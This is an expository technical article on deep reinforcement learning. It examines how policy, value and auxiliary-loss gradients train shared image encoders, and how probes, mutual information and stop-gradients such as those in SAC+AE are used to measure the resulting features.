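# How policy and value gradients shape shared encoders in deep reinforcement learning

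## How losses reach an encoder and how its features are measured

Deep reinforcement learning trains a neural network to act by trial and error. The network, called an agent, receives an observation such as a screen image and picks an action. The environment returns a new observation and a numerical reward. Training adjusts the network's weights so that the agent collects more reward over time.

An agent that works from images usually has an encoder, the part of the network that turns an observation into a vector or map of features. Small networks on top of the encoder, called heads, each turn those features into one output, such as a choice of action or an estimate of future reward. Each head has its own loss, whose gradient can flow back through the head into the encoder. Only some of these losses depend on reward. Since 2016 researchers have blocked the gradients one at a time to find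 out how much of what an encoder learns comes from reward, how much from other losses, and how much from the images the agent collects.

### The losses and their sum

An agent's actor chooses actions according to a rule called the policy. Its critic estimates future reward, called the value, and the agent uses this estimate to train the actor. *An Invitation to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Jaeger and Geiger, 2023) derives the losses for both from supervised learning. In its simplest form, the policy loss for an action $a$ in state $s$ is $-A \log \pi(a|s)$, where $\pi(a|s)$ is the probability the policy gives to the action and $A$, the advantage, is how much better the action turned out than the critic estimated. Minimising this loss makes actions with a positive advantage more likely. The value loss is the squared difference between the critic's estimate and a target. The target is either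 the reward the agent went on to collect or a "bootstrapped" figure, which uses the critic's own later estimate in place of rewards not yet seen. Training normally treats the target as a constant, so no gradient flows through it.

This research often uses two actor-critic algorithms, proximal policy optimisation (PPO) and soft actor-critic (SAC). PPO collects a batch of experience with the current policy, trains on it for a few passes and then discards it. SAC keeps old experience in a replay buffer and trains the actor to pick actions that the critic estimates to have high value, so the gradient of its policy loss passes through the critic. Other agents have no actor and take the action with the highest estimated value.

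When actor and critic share one encoder, a PPO agent minimises the policy loss plus a weighted value loss plus a small term that encourages random actions. This is still a normal design: the agent in *Relative Value Learning* (2026) puts a policy head and a value head on one convolutional encoder and trains everything on a weighted sum of this kind. With further losses added, the total is

$$L = L_\pi + c_V L_V + \sum_k c_k L_k$$

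where $L_\pi$ is the policy loss, $L_V$ the value loss, the $L_k$ any other terms, and the $c$'s weights that the researcher picks. Write $z$ for the features and $\eta$ for the encoder's weights. By the chain rule, the gradient that reaches the encoder from one observation is

$$\nabla_\eta L = J^\top \Big( g_\pi + c_V\, g_V + \sum_k c_k\, g_k \Big)$$

where $J$ is the derivative of the features with respect to the encoder's weights, and each $g$ is the derivative of one loss with respect to the features. The losses meet only inside the bracket. Each contributes a direction in which it would like the features to move, and the encoder follows the weighted sum.

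A stop-gradient between the encoder and a head leaves the forward computation unchanged but blocks the gradient on the way back, which removes a term from that bracket. A stop-gradient in front of the value head sets $g_V$ to zero for the encoder, but the value head still learns from the features it receives. The encoder is detached if neither the policy loss nor the value loss reaches it. Training is end-to-end if policy or value gradients reach every layer of the encoder.

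In *Memory-State Critic for Asymmetric Actor-Critic with Application to Vision-Based Pursuit-Evasion*, Louette, Sánchez Roncero and colleagues (2026) train a simulated quadrotor to chase another one using a camera. The critic reads the memory that the policy's recurrent encoder builds from past images, but a stop-gradient keeps the value loss out of that encoder, so only the policy loss trains it. They say they do this because the value loss would otherwise pull the memory towards lower value error, which earlier work had found to destabilise PPO-like training. The four critics they compare differ only in their inputs, so the comparison does not measure the stop-gradient's effect.

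Giving the actor and critic separate encoders has a similar effect. The policy loss then trains only the actor's encoder and the value loss only the critic's, unless the researcher adds value distillation, which also trains the actor's encoder to predict values through an extra head.

An auxiliary loss is any loss that trains the encoder alongside the policy and value losses, and it may depend on reward. The UNREAL agent, from *Reinforcement Learning with Unsupervised Auxiliary Tasks* (2016), adds three kinds of auxiliary loss to an actor-critic loss on shared weights. The first trains the agent to control changes in the screen's pixels, without using the game's reward. The second trains it to predict reward, and the third repeats the value loss on stored experience, so both send reward gradients into the encoder, as the policy loss does. Self-supervised losses are a narrower category in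 which the targets come from the observations themselves, as when a head reconstructs the image or matches two views of the same moment.

Each loss's share of the total depends on more than its weight $c$. The value gradient grows with the value error, which depends on the scale of the rewards, so the same weight can make the value loss a minor influence in one game and the main one in another.

### A worked example

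A small example uses an encoder with two inputs and two features. Its weight matrix $W$ starts as the 2×2 identity, so the features initially equal the inputs. The value head has weights $w = (1, 0)$, so it uses only the first feature. The input is $x = (1, 2)$, the target value is 3, the loss is half the squared error and the step size is 0.1.

The features are (1, 2) and the prediction is 1, which is 2 too low. The derivative of the loss with respect to the features is the error times the head's weights, $-2 \times (1, 0) = (-2, 0)$. Multiplying each entry by the input gives the gradient for the matching row of $W$, which is (−2, −4) for the first row and (0, 0) for the second. One step with the head held fixed changes the first row to (1.2, 0.4), leaves the second at (0, 1), and raises the prediction to 2.

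An added auxiliary head predicts the second input as 0.5 times the second feature. Its prediction is 1 and its target is 2. The error of −1, times the head weight of 0.5, gives a derivative of −0.5 on the second feature and a gradient of (−0.5, −1) on the second row. One step changes that row to (0.05, 1.1) and leaves the first row unchanged.

| Update | First row of W | Second row of W | Value head | Predicted value |
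|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | 1 |
| Value loss into the encoder, head fixed | (1.2, 0.4) | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | 2 |
| Auxiliary loss only | (1, 0) | (0.05, 1.1) | (1, 0) | 1 |
| Value and auxiliary losses together | (1.2, 0.4) | (0.05, 1.1) | (1, 0) | 2 |
| Value loss behind a stop-gradient, head trained | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (1.2, 0.4) | 2 |

At any one step, the value loss trains only the features its head already uses, in proportion to the weight the head gives them. In practice, the head learns too. If the head and encoder take the first step together, the head's weight on the second feature rises from 0 to 0.4, so the next value-loss step also updates the encoder's second row. The changes are only −0.008 and −0.016, because the prediction is now 3.2 and most of the error is gone. Once the first feature is enough to predict the value, little error remains to train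 the second. An auxiliary loss that depends on the second feature has its own error, so it continues to train that feature.

The policy loss follows the same logic with a different head. Suppose the policy head gives each action a score, with weights $u_a$ on the features, and turns the scores into probabilities. The derivative of the policy loss with respect to the features is then

$$g_\pi = -A\,\Big(u_a - \sum_b \pi(b|s)\, u_b\Big)$$

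The bracket is the chosen action's weights minus the average over all actions. A feature that raises every action's score equally therefore cancels out, even if it is closely related to future reward. The value loss can train such a feature, which is one reason to expect an actor and a critic to train a shared encoder toward different features.

### Three routes from reward to features

The gradient is the first and most obvious way for reward to shape features, and the only one that a stop-gradient blocks.

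Reward also affects which images the agent sees. As Jaeger and Geiger point out, an agent's training data typically come from its own exploration, whereas supervised learning starts from a fixed dataset. For example, the data include images of a maze's second room only if the policy has learned to reach it. An encoder trained only to reconstruct images will therefore learn different features depending on whether the policy reaches that room, even though the encoder receives no reward gradient. This data-collection effect can be subtle. Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025), in *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, found signs that even a separate critic changes what the actor's observations contain by influencing the policy.

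The third route is through the researcher's choices about training. Stooke, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Decoupling Representation Learning from Reinforcement Learning*, trained encoders without policy or value gradients, but in one maze task they sampled the encoder's training images according to the rewards around them. They also doubled the rate of encoder updates in one robot task. UNREAL also prioritizes stored sequences according to their immediate reward. In a milder form of this influence, people who build agents commonly choose loss weights, image augmentations and learning rates based on the agent's score.

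Detaching an encoder therefore shows that its features were learned without reward gradients, but not that they were learned without reward. To remove reward's effect on data collection too, an experimenter has to train the encoder on images from a policy that never learned from reward, such as one that acts at random. Training two encoders on the same stored images is a weaker control because it makes the effect equal for both without removing it. Blocking gradients in the network also can't remove reward's influence on the researcher's choices, which would require fixing the settings before anyone has looked at a score.

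### Scores, and where they come from

The simplest measure of an encoder is the agent's score, and most scores in this literature come from four families of tasks. In the DeepMind Control Suite, the agent moves simulated robots with continuous commands in locomotion and manipulation tasks. Atari is a set of arcade-style video games with a small number of discrete actions. DeepMind Lab puts the agent inside three-dimensional mazes, where it sees only part of its surroundings at any time. Procgen is a set of 16 games whose levels a program generates from a random seed, so researchers can train an agent on some levels and test it on others.

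If an agent with a detached encoder scores as well as one trained end-to-end, then reward gradients were not necessary for learning features that good on that task. The two encoders may still have different features. In the worked example, the value loss trained the encoder in one network and only the head in another. Both networks compute the value as 1.2 times the first input plus 0.4 times the second, so they agree on every input even though their encoders differ. In a real agent, the layers above the encoder are larger than one linear head and can compensate for greater differences between encoders.

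A lower score can also be ambiguous. The features may lack something the policy needs, or the heads may have trouble adapting to an encoder that keeps changing. Freezing the encoder while the policy and value heads train rules out the second explanation. Stooke and colleagues did this by collecting demonstrations in each environment, training the encoder on them without reward, and then training a new agent on top of the frozen encoder. The demonstrations came from partly trained reinforcement-learning agents, so reward had already influenced the choice of images. They froze only the convolutional encoder, and the agent's later layers still learned from the policy and value losses. Descriptions of an encoder as "frozen" or "detached" therefore need to specify which layers are meant.

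### Linear probes

A linear probe is a linear model trained on fixed features to test whether some quantity, such as the position of a ball, can be read from them. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes Alain and Bengio's 2017 work as an early and influential use of probes. The usual measure of a probe's success is $R^2$, the share of the quantity's variance that the probe predicts. Researchers keep probes simple because a large nonlinear probe may learn the task by itself and reveal little about the features.

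Even a linear probe can succeed on untrained features. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, showed this in a simulation. They scrambled two numbers through 256 random cosine functions and fed the result to a small network with random weights. Once the network was about 100 units wide, a linear probe recovered the two numbers almost perfectly.

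A reverse test measured how much of the variance in the features the two numbers could predict. At a width of 1,024, the proportion was about 0.2 for the untrained network, 0.78 for a trained one, and 0.99 for one trained with a penalty on large weights. The ordinary probe, which predicts the numbers from the features, gave an $R^2$ of 1.000 for both trained networks and close to 1 for the untrained one. So a quantity can be predicted almost perfectly from the features and still explain only a small part of their variance.

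Their experiments use vision models, but the argument applies to any encoder with enough features. A probe result for a trained agent is much more informative when compared with the same probe on an untrained encoder of the same shape. In the worked example, every linear probe for either input already succeeds on the untrained encoder and still succeeds after a value-loss step.

A poor probe result is also hard to interpret, since it can depend on the type of probe. The survey describes language-model studies in which a nonlinear probe recovered grammatical structure more accurately than comparable linear ones. Even when a probe can recover information, the agent may not make good use of it. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026), an attempt to reproduce a model called LeWorldModel that learns to predict how its environment changes, describes an example from the original work.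 A probe recovered the agent's position from the model's features with a correlation of about 0.996. The model matched or beat a rival called PLDM across the probing measures, but did worse when a planner used it to choose actions. The original authors suspected that the cause was the prediction of future features or the planning procedure, not the encoder.

### Mutual information

Mutual information drops the requirement that the readout be linear. It measures how much knowing the features $Z$ reduces uncertainty about some other quantity $Y$:

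$$I(Z;Y) = H(Z) + H(Y) - H(Z,Y)$$

where $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. Garcin and colleagues use it to ask how much an encoder's features reveal about which level the agent is playing, how much reward will follow, which action the agent took, and what the next features will be.

Features computed from an observation $O$ cannot contain more information about $Y$ than $O$ does, so Garcin and colleagues also divide $I(Z;Y)$ by $I(O;Y)$ to help separate the encoder's effect from that of data collection. If one agent's features carry more value information than another's but the ratio is the same, the more likely explanation is that the first agent's policy visits more informative states, not that its encoder extracts more from each image.

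Nobody can compute these quantities exactly for images, so Garcin and colleagues estimate them from the distance between each data point and its third-nearest neighbour, in a sample of 4,096 time steps per agent. They report that other settings of the estimator gave broadly similar results. But a Procgen image has 12,288 numbers, and the estimator sometimes underestimates the information in the observations, which can push the ratio above its theoretical limit of 1. Garcin and colleagues cap the ratio at 1, so a value close to 1 is less informative than it looks.

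Even an exact estimate of the mutual information between the features and $Y$ would not show whether a small head can extract that information. Any invertible transformation of the features leaves the mutual information unchanged, so a small head may be unable to predict $Y$ well even when the mutual information is high.

### Attention maps

Two kinds of map show which parts of an image an agent responds to. An attention map shows how strongly the encoder's features respond at each place in the image. A saliency map shows how much an output, such as the predicted value, would change if a given pixel changed. Unlike a single number, either map can reveal that an agent responds to the score display and not to the ball.

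Neither saliency maps nor attention maps identify what the features encode about a location. A bright patch over a ball could reflect features for its position, its colour or only its presence. Another drawback of saliency maps is that they describe the encoder and the head together. In the worked example, the derivative of the predicted value with respect to the two inputs is (1.2, 0.4) whether the value loss trained the encoder or only the head, so the two saliency maps would be identical. An attention map taken from the encoder alone avoids that problem, but a strong response does not prove that the policy depends on it.

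## What can be read from features trained by reward alone: Atari probes (2016–2022)

In 2016 two groups independently added extra losses to the same kind of agent, and both agents learned faster. The gains suggested that the encoder had missed something useful when trained on the policy and value losses alone. To find out what was missing, *Loss is its own Reward* (Shelhamer, Mahmoudieh and colleagues, 2016) froze the encoder of an Atari agent that had learned only from reward, then trained new heads on it for the extra tasks.

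Both groups started from A3C, an actor-critic algorithm in which many copies of an agent play in parallel and update one set of weights. Its policy and value heads share an encoder.

### Extra losses on an A3C agent

The other group's agent was UNREAL, from *Reinforcement Learning with Unsupervised Auxiliary Tasks*. For pixel control, the agent divides the image into a grid and trains an auxiliary head to learn which actions change the pixels in each cell the most. For reward prediction, another head takes features from three recent frames and classifies the next reward as positive, negative or zero. Rewards are rare in many games, so the agent trains this head on equal numbers of rewarded and unrewarded cases. It uses the prediction only to train features, so the skewed sample does not directly bias its policy or value estimates.

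UNREAL averaged 87% of an expert human's score on a set of three-dimensional mazes, against 54% for plain A3C, and learned about ten times faster. On Atari it averaged 880% of the expert score. It also clearly beat an A3C agent with an added reconstruction loss, so the gain did not come simply from having an extra loss. But UNREAL's overall score doesn't show how much of the gain came from pixel control and how much came from the extra reward gradients that reward prediction and value replay provide.

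Shelhamer and colleagues used a smaller network and six Atari games. They also had a reward-prediction task, which they counted as self-supervised although its targets are rewards. Two other tasks used no rewards. In dynamics verification, they replaced one frame in a short sequence with a nearby one, and the head was trained to identify the replacement. In inverse dynamics, the head was trained to predict which actions the agent took between frames. For comparison, they included two methods that learn to reconstruct or generate images, a variational autoencoder (VAE) and a BiGAN.

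They first used the tasks for pretraining. A random policy collected 100,000 transitions per game, the encoder learned from these, and ordinary A3C training followed with new policy and value heads. Pretraining on reward, dynamics and inverse dynamics together led to final scores between 99% and 111% of those without pretraining. The area under the learning curve, a measure of how quickly the agent improves, was 1.3 times as large on average over the full 60 million updates and 2.7 times as large over the first 10 million.

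Single tasks were less dependable. Dynamics verification alone raised the final score to 105% of the baseline in Q*bert but cut it to 37% in Breakout, and BiGAN pretraining reduced the Breakout score to 1%. Shelhamer and colleagues attribute such failures to pretraining runs that diverged.

Pretraining helped most early on, when the agent still saw much the same images as a random policy. In Pong they also trained the auxiliary losses alongside A3C, on images from the current policy. With every auxiliary task, the agent then learned at least as efficiently as it had with pretraining, and inverse dynamics, which had failed as pretraining, beat the baseline. They attribute this to the changing images. But joint training also keeps the auxiliary loss active throughout, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the changing images.

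### Decoding the extra tasks from a frozen encoder

Features learned from reward were useful for the game that produced them. Shelhamer and colleagues erased the policy and value heads of a trained agent, then retrained the whole network. The agent regained its score far faster than it had first reached it. The researchers took this as evidence that learning features is a bottleneck in ordinary training.

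For the reverse test, they froze the encoder after A3C training. They attached each task's head to the layer that feeds the policy and value heads, then trained the new head on images from the final policy. The table gives each result as a percentage of the task's result when its loss also trained the encoder.

| Task | Pong | Q*bert | Seaquest | Space Invaders | BeamRider | Breakout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
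| Reward prediction | 99% | 63% | 67% | 29% | 25% | 44% |
| Dynamics verification | 91% | 33% | 43% | 38% | 42% | 117% |
| Inverse dynamics | 56% | 62% | 58% | 69% | 62% | 81% |
| VAE reconstruction | diverged | 71% | diverged | 72% | 65% | diverged |

Excluding reconstruction, 14 of the 18 results fell by more than 30%. The heads did even worse when trained and tested on images from the initial random policy, though the paper has no figures for this. Shelhamer and colleagues concluded that the features were closely tuned to the current policy and perhaps narrowly tuned to the rewarded task.

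The reward row fits the second part of that conclusion poorly. The encoder reached only 25% in BeamRider and 29% in Space Invaders when predicting the next reward, though an encoder specialised for a game's rewards should do this well. One possible reason is that neither of A3C's losses requires predicting the next reward in isolation. Breakout is another awkward case, because the reward-trained encoder did better at dynamics verification than one trained for that task.

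The percentages are also not corrected for chance. In dynamics verification, guessing is right 25% of the time. A network trained for this task reached 92.8% accuracy in Q*bert on images from a random policy. If it did about as well on the final policy's images, the frozen encoder's 33% corresponds to an accuracy of about 31%, which is little better than guessing. For inverse dynamics in Q*bert, even a network with a trainable encoder reached only 17.5% on the random policy's images, against 16.7% for chance. The 62% in the inverse dynamics column therefore means very little unless a trained policy's actions are easier to infer.

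A larger gap in the test is the lack of an untrained encoder for comparison. A reward-trained encoder that falls short of the high standard set by an encoder trained for the task can still be much better than random weights, or worse than them if training removed information that was there at the start.

### Labelled game variables

Anand, Racah and colleagues (2019) provided that comparison in *Unsupervised State Representation Learning in Atari*. An Atari game keeps its state in 128 bytes of memory, and they used annotated source code to work out what the bytes mean. Their benchmark has 308 labelled variables across 22 games, such as the positions of the player and the ball, the score and the number of lives. A linear probe on a frozen encoder predicts which of 256 possible values each variable has. They report the F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1.

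The benchmark mainly tested encoders that learn without reward. One of these was ST-DIM, which the same paper introduced and which trains an encoder to match parts of one frame with the frame that follows it. An appendix adds encoders from PPO agents trained for 50 million steps. The table shows some of the results, all on images that a trained PPO agent collected.

| Game | Agent's score | Most common value | Untrained encoder | PPO encoder | ST-DIM encoder | Encoder trained on the labels |
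|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.79 | 0.87 |
| Breakout | 580 | 0.09 | 0.34 | 0.23 | 0.66 | 0.87 |
| Seaquest | 1,620 | 0.29 | 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 0 | 0.08 | 0.68 | 0.07 | 0.76 | 0.88 |
| Tennis | −4.3 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.61 |
| Mean of 22 games | | 0.11 | 0.38 | 0.27 | 0.62 | 0.78 |

On average, PPO training made these variables harder to read from the encoder than they were with random weights. The PPO encoder did worse than the untrained one in 20 games, tied with it in Asteroids and did better only in Tennis.

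Some of the agents had hardly learned to play. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent scored no points, and a probe trained on its features did no better than always guessing the most common value. But failed agents do not explain the whole result, because the PPO encoder still averages lower than the untrained one (0.26 versus 0.35) when the five games with a mean agent score of zero or below are excluded.

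Probe scores also depended on which policy produced the images. The untrained encoder averaged 0.44 on images from a random policy and 0.38 on images from the PPO agent, and every other method in the main comparison also did better on the random policy's images. So images from a random policy are not harder to probe in general. This gives some support to Shelhamer and colleagues, whose reward-trained features did worse on such images, although their tasks were different.

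Anand and colleagues call the PPO result preliminary and ask for tests on other policies and models. The probe's scoring also treats a prediction that is one pixel off as a complete miss, so an encoder could track a ball's approximate height well enough to play and still get a low F1 score.

### Missing information or a difficult readout

In Pong, the PPO agent won by the maximum margin of 21 points, yet the probe recovered almost nothing from its features. The agent's policy head was a single linear layer, so good actions must have been linearly readable from those features. One explanation is that a Pong player mostly needs to know whether the ball is above or below the paddle. A feature encoding this relative position would support excellent play without revealing the exact position of either object. If so, the encoder did drop information, but the policy didn't need it.

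Information can also be present in a form that is hard to learn from. Norton (2026), in *Why Units Die in the Layer After a Frozen Random Encoder*, studied agents whose convolutional layers kept their random starting weights. Five such agents finished Pong with scores between +16 and +20, so the layers' output contained enough information to play well. But they needed at least 8.9 times as many steps as an agent with a trained encoder to reach an average score of zero.

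Much of the delay in Pong came from the constant bright background. It pushed the encoder's outputs far from zero compared with how much they varied, so most units in the next layer output zero for every screen and stopped learning. Norton subtracted the average screen from every input without changing the encoder's weights. All the agents then reached a training score of 18 within 5 million steps, about as fast as agents with a trained encoder on the original screens, whereas none had reached it in 50 million steps before the change. In Breakout, the same subtraction still left a large gap between these agents and those with a trained encoder. Most of the comparisons use one run per encoder in each setting.

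A head on a frozen encoder can therefore fail, or learn extremely slowly, even when the information it needs is available. This makes the low percentages in the 2016 test weaker evidence that information was missing. It is less clear that this specific problem affected that test, because Norton also found that a trained encoder moved its outputs closer to zero early in training.

The two explanations are also easy to confuse in newer work. *SkyNet* (2026) describes linear probes on the frozen features of a card-playing agent, with and without auxiliary heads, over 44,179 decisions. The probes easily recovered the number of face-down cards in every version, with an $R^2$ of 0.75 to 0.85. For the true difference in score, which depends on hidden cards, $R^2$ was −1.06 without the auxiliary heads and −0.33 with them, so both probes did worse than always guessing the average. The researchers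 conclude that the version without auxiliary heads discards hidden information entirely, but the probe shows only that this information was not linearly readable. The same caution applies to probes of robot body positions in SAC+AE and to probes of value networks trained by classification.

### Probes that predict an agent's score

If an agent does not need every variable in a game, a probe for something closer to its task might better indicate how well it will play. Zhang, GX-Chen and colleagues (2022) tried two such probes in *Light-weight probing of unsupervised representations for Reinforcement Learning*. The first predicts whether a reward occurs in a given state, and the second predicts which action a fully trained agent took there.

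Their encoders were pretrained without the game's rewards, on 1.5 million stored frames per game from a partly trained agent. They froze each encoder, ran the probes, and then trained a value head on it for 100,000 steps in nine games. A probe took ten minutes on one graphics processor, compared with 8 to 12 hours for each training run.

Encoders that scored higher on the reward probe generally also produced better agents. Across the nine pretraining set-ups listed, the probe's F1 score ranged from 52.7% to 70.3%, and the agents' average scores ranged from 0.24 to 0.96, where 0 is random play and 1 is human performance. The rank correlation between the two works out at about 0.93. The reported correlation for the action probe is weaker, at 0.39.

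The size of the performance gap between agents using different encoders was much harder to predict. Two set-ups with reward F1 scores of 67.4 and 67.7 led to agents that scored 0.50 and 0.83. Zhang and colleagues also warn that the reward probe is uninformative when rewards are too easy to detect, because even an untrained encoder would pass.

In *On the Importance of Feature Decorrelation for Unsupervised Representation Learning*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2023) later ran both probes on 11 pretrained encoders in 26 Atari games. Their results imply rank correlations with the agents' scores of about 0.95 for the reward probe and 0.89 for the action probe, so the reward probe's advantage was much smaller in this larger sample.

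None of these encoders had learned from the game's rewards, and the relationship may not hold for encoders that have. In the 2016 experiments, the A3C agent scored 5,061 in BeamRider, compared with 4,092 for DQN, an earlier agent with a network of the same size. But reward prediction from the frozen A3C features was worse in BeamRider than in any other game tested.

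## Blocking the actor's gradient: SAC+AE (2019)

Probing a finished encoder cannot show which loss helped or harmed it during training. In *Improving Sample Efficiency in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning from Images*, Yarats, Zhang and colleagues (2019) changed which gradients reached a SAC agent's encoder as the agent learned. Their final agent, SAC+AE, trains the convolutional layers shared by the actor and critic with the value loss and an image-reconstruction loss, but not the policy loss. Many later agents keep this arrangement.

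### The gap between images and true state

The first experiment compared two versions of SAC on six tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite. One version received the simulated robot's true state, a list of 5 to 24 numbers such as joint positions and velocities. The other received three consecutive 84×84 colour images and had no auxiliary loss. The maximum score in each task is 1,000. The table also includes PlaNet, an agent that learns a model of its environment from images with several extra losses.

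| Task | Episodes | SAC from images | PlaNet from images | SAC from true state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| finger_spin | 1,000 | 645 | 659 | 945 |
| walker_walk | 1,000 | 33 | 949 | 974 |
| ball_in_cup_catch | 2,000 | 593 | 861 | 981 |
| cartpole_swingup | 2,000 | 758 | 802 | 860 |
| reacher_easy | 2,500 | 121 | 949 | 953 |
| cheetah_run | 3,000 | 366 | 701 | 836 |

SAC learned almost nothing from images in walker_walk. PlaNet scored 949 on the same task, so the images contained enough information to solve it. Yarats and colleagues concluded that SAC's difficulty was in learning compact features.

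The two SAC agents also collected different experience. In an appendix, Yarats and colleagues removed that difference by training new agents on the same fixed data, collected by a trained SAC+AE agent. The agent that learned from images then did better than the one that learned from the true state. They suggest that the data suited the image-based agent because a policy of the same kind had collected it. A gap in scores between agents that collect their own data therefore can't be attributed to the encoder alone.

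### From alternating training to SAC+AE

Some earlier image-based agents trained the encoder separately from the policy. Lange and Riedmiller's 2010 agent used a deep autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into features and reconstructs the image from them. According to Yarats and colleagues, this agent had to recompute the features of all its stored experience after every autoencoder update, which made it impractical for larger problems. In 2015, Finn and colleagues avoided this recomputation by pretraining an autoencoder for real robots, but they still trained the policy separately.

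Yarats and colleagues first tested a similar two-stage method. They used a β-VAE, an autoencoder that adds random noise to its features and uses a penalty, weighted by β, to keep their distribution close to a standard one. They pretrained it on images collected by a random policy, then alternated between training SAC for N steps on the frozen encoder and training the autoencoder further. Neither the policy loss nor the value loss updated the encoder.

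The SAC+AE paper varied N, the number of policy updates between encoder updates, from infinity, where the encoder stayed fixed after pretraining, down to 1. More frequent encoder updates produced better agents, but none matched SAC trained on the true state.

Smaller N brought an improvement even though no reward gradient reached the encoder. One likely reason is the data-collection effect, since a random policy rarely gets a walker into mid-stride. More frequent updates may also have helped by giving the autoencoder more training. The experiment does not separate these explanations.

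Yarats and colleagues thought the gap remained because the encoder wasn't trained for the task itself. They therefore let the policy and value losses also update the encoder in the N = 1 version, and tuned β again. Training became unstable, and the agent did worse than the one whose encoder had received no reward gradients.

They found two causes. Lowering β made training more stable and raised scores, which suggested that the noise in the features was harmful. They replaced the β-VAE with a deterministic autoencoder, whose loss is

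$$L_{\text{rec}} = -\log p_\theta(o|z) + \lambda_z \|z\|^2 + \lambda_\theta \|\theta\|^2$$

where $o$ is the image, $z$ its features and $\theta$ the decoder's weights. The two penalties, with weights of $10^{-6}$ and $10^{-7}$, keep the features and decoder weights small. The second cause was the policy loss. Blocking its gradient before the convolutional layers improved the results considerably.

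SAC+AE blocks the actor's gradient only in the convolutional layers of the encoder, which the actor and critic share. The actor and critic each have their own linear layer that reduces the convolutional output to 50 features. The policy loss trains the actor's linear layer and head, while the value and reconstruction losses train the critic's linear layer and the shared convolutional layers.

Yarats and colleagues found that blocking the actor's gradient also slowed the flow of training signal to the encoder. To compensate, they sped up updates to the convolutional layers of the target network, a slowly updated copy of the critic that supplies the bootstrapped targets. At each update, the weights in these layers moved 5% of the way towards the critic's current weights, while the target network's other weights moved 1%.

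The finished agent matched PlaNet and another model-based agent, SLAC, on the six tasks. It outperformed both when the background was full of moving coloured balls. Its scores changed little with the size of the autoencoder.

The experiments don't fully establish what the value gradient contributed. Yarats and colleagues compared SAC+AE with a fully detached encoder, but that encoder came from the noisy β-VAE. They did not test the deterministic autoencoder with both the policy and value gradients blocked. SAC+AE's advantage could therefore come from the value loss, the better autoencoder or both. Contrastive encoders, which learn by matching views of the same image, later succeeded with both gradients blocked.

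### Why the policy loss disrupts a shared encoder

SAC's policy loss depends on $Q(o,a)$, the critic's estimate of the value of taking action $a$ after seeing $o$. Yarats and colleagues point out that if this loss updates a shared encoder, it also changes the critic's estimate.

Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues (2023), in *When Do Transformers Shine in RL?*, worked out the problem mathematically for agents whose encoder summarises a history of observations with a recurrent network or a transformer. An earlier version of their code gave the actor and critic separate encoders because sharing one made gradients unstable. They examined that code and traced the instability mainly to the actor's loss.

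Let $f_\eta$ be the encoder, $\pi_\nu$ the policy head and $Q_\omega$ the critic's head. With separate encoders, and leaving out SAC's extra term for random actions, the actor's loss is

$$L_\pi^{\text{separate}} = -Q_\omega\big(f_{\eta_Q}(o),\ \pi_\nu(f_{\eta_\pi}(o))\big)$$

The actor can reduce this loss only by changing its action. With a shared encoder, the same weights $\eta$ appear twice:

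$$L_\pi^{\text{shared}} = -Q_\omega\big(f_\eta(o),\ \pi_\nu(f_\eta(o))\big)$$

The gradient for the encoder then has two parts:

$$\nabla_\eta L_\pi^{\text{shared}} = -J^\top\Big(\underbrace{\Big(\frac{\partial \pi_\nu}{\partial z}\Big)^{\!\top}\nabla_a Q_\omega}_{\text{through the action}} + \underbrace{\nabla_z Q_\omega}_{\text{extra: through the critic}}\Big)$$

As before, $J$ is the derivative of the features with respect to the encoder's weights. The part through the action changes the features so that the policy head picks an action with a higher estimated value. The extra part changes them so that the critic estimates a higher value for the same action. If one optimiser minimises the sum of the policy and value losses, the critic's head also receives the gradient $-\nabla_\omega Q_\omega$, which raises its estimates directly.

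For example, suppose the encoder multiplies an input of 1 by a weight of 1, so the feature is $z = 1$. The policy head outputs $a = z$, and the critic computes $Q = 2z - (a-1)^2$. The action's true value is $2 - (a-1)^2$. The agent already takes the best action, 1, and the critic correctly values it at 2.

The gradient through the action is zero because no other action is better, but the gradient through the critic is nonzero. One step of size 0.1 on the shared loss raises the encoder's weight to 1.2, which changes the action to 1.2 and the critic's estimate to 2.36. The policy loss improves from −2 to −2.36, but the action's true value falls to 1.96. The value loss would then lower the estimate, so the two losses push the same weights in opposite directions.

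Ni and colleagues fix this by treating the critic, including its use of the encoder, as a constant in the actor's loss:

$$L_\pi^{\text{corrected}} = -Q_{\bar\omega}\big(f_{\bar\eta}(o),\ \pi_\nu(f_\eta(o))\big)$$

A bar marks weights that receive no gradient from this loss. In the example, the encoder's weight now stays at 1. In general, the policy loss still trains the shared encoder, but only through the action. The separate value loss continues to train the critic and encoder.

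SAC+AE also blocks the path through the action, at least for the convolutional layers. Ni and colleagues compared their correction with this stricter kind of blocking in preliminary tests on PyBullet, a set of simulated robot tasks. They report negligible differences in performance but give no figures, and they used their own version in all their main experiments.

Their derivation changes how to read the 2019 result. Yarats and colleagues showed that the policy gradient was harmful in their shared encoder, but they removed both parts of it at once. If the extra part caused the harm, policy gradients are not harmful in themselves, and blocking the whole gradient also discards a usable training signal.

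The evidence for this reading is still limited. The PyBullet agents received lists of numbers and had memory encoders, so their results may not apply to convolutional layers learning from images. Even with the correction, the critic's input features still change as a side effect when the policy loss updates the shared encoder through the action, though no longer in a direction chosen to raise the critic's estimates.

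*A New Perspective on Transformers in Online Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control* (2025) provides further evidence that a policy loss can train a shared encoder. It compares three agents that learn from stored experience. One has separate transformers for the actor and critic, one has a shared transformer trained by both losses, and one has a shared transformer trained only by the policy loss. The separate and policy-only versions were stable and performed similarly. When both losses trained the shared transformer, gradients grew to extreme values and training collapsed. One list in the paper swaps the descriptions of the two shared versions, but the paper's figure caption and practical advice support this reading.

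The paper attributes the collapse to a conflict between maximising reward and minimising value error. The extra gradient through the critic could also cause it, and the results from the three agents alone don't show which explanation is right. Either way, a policy loss could train the shared transformer once the value loss no longer did.

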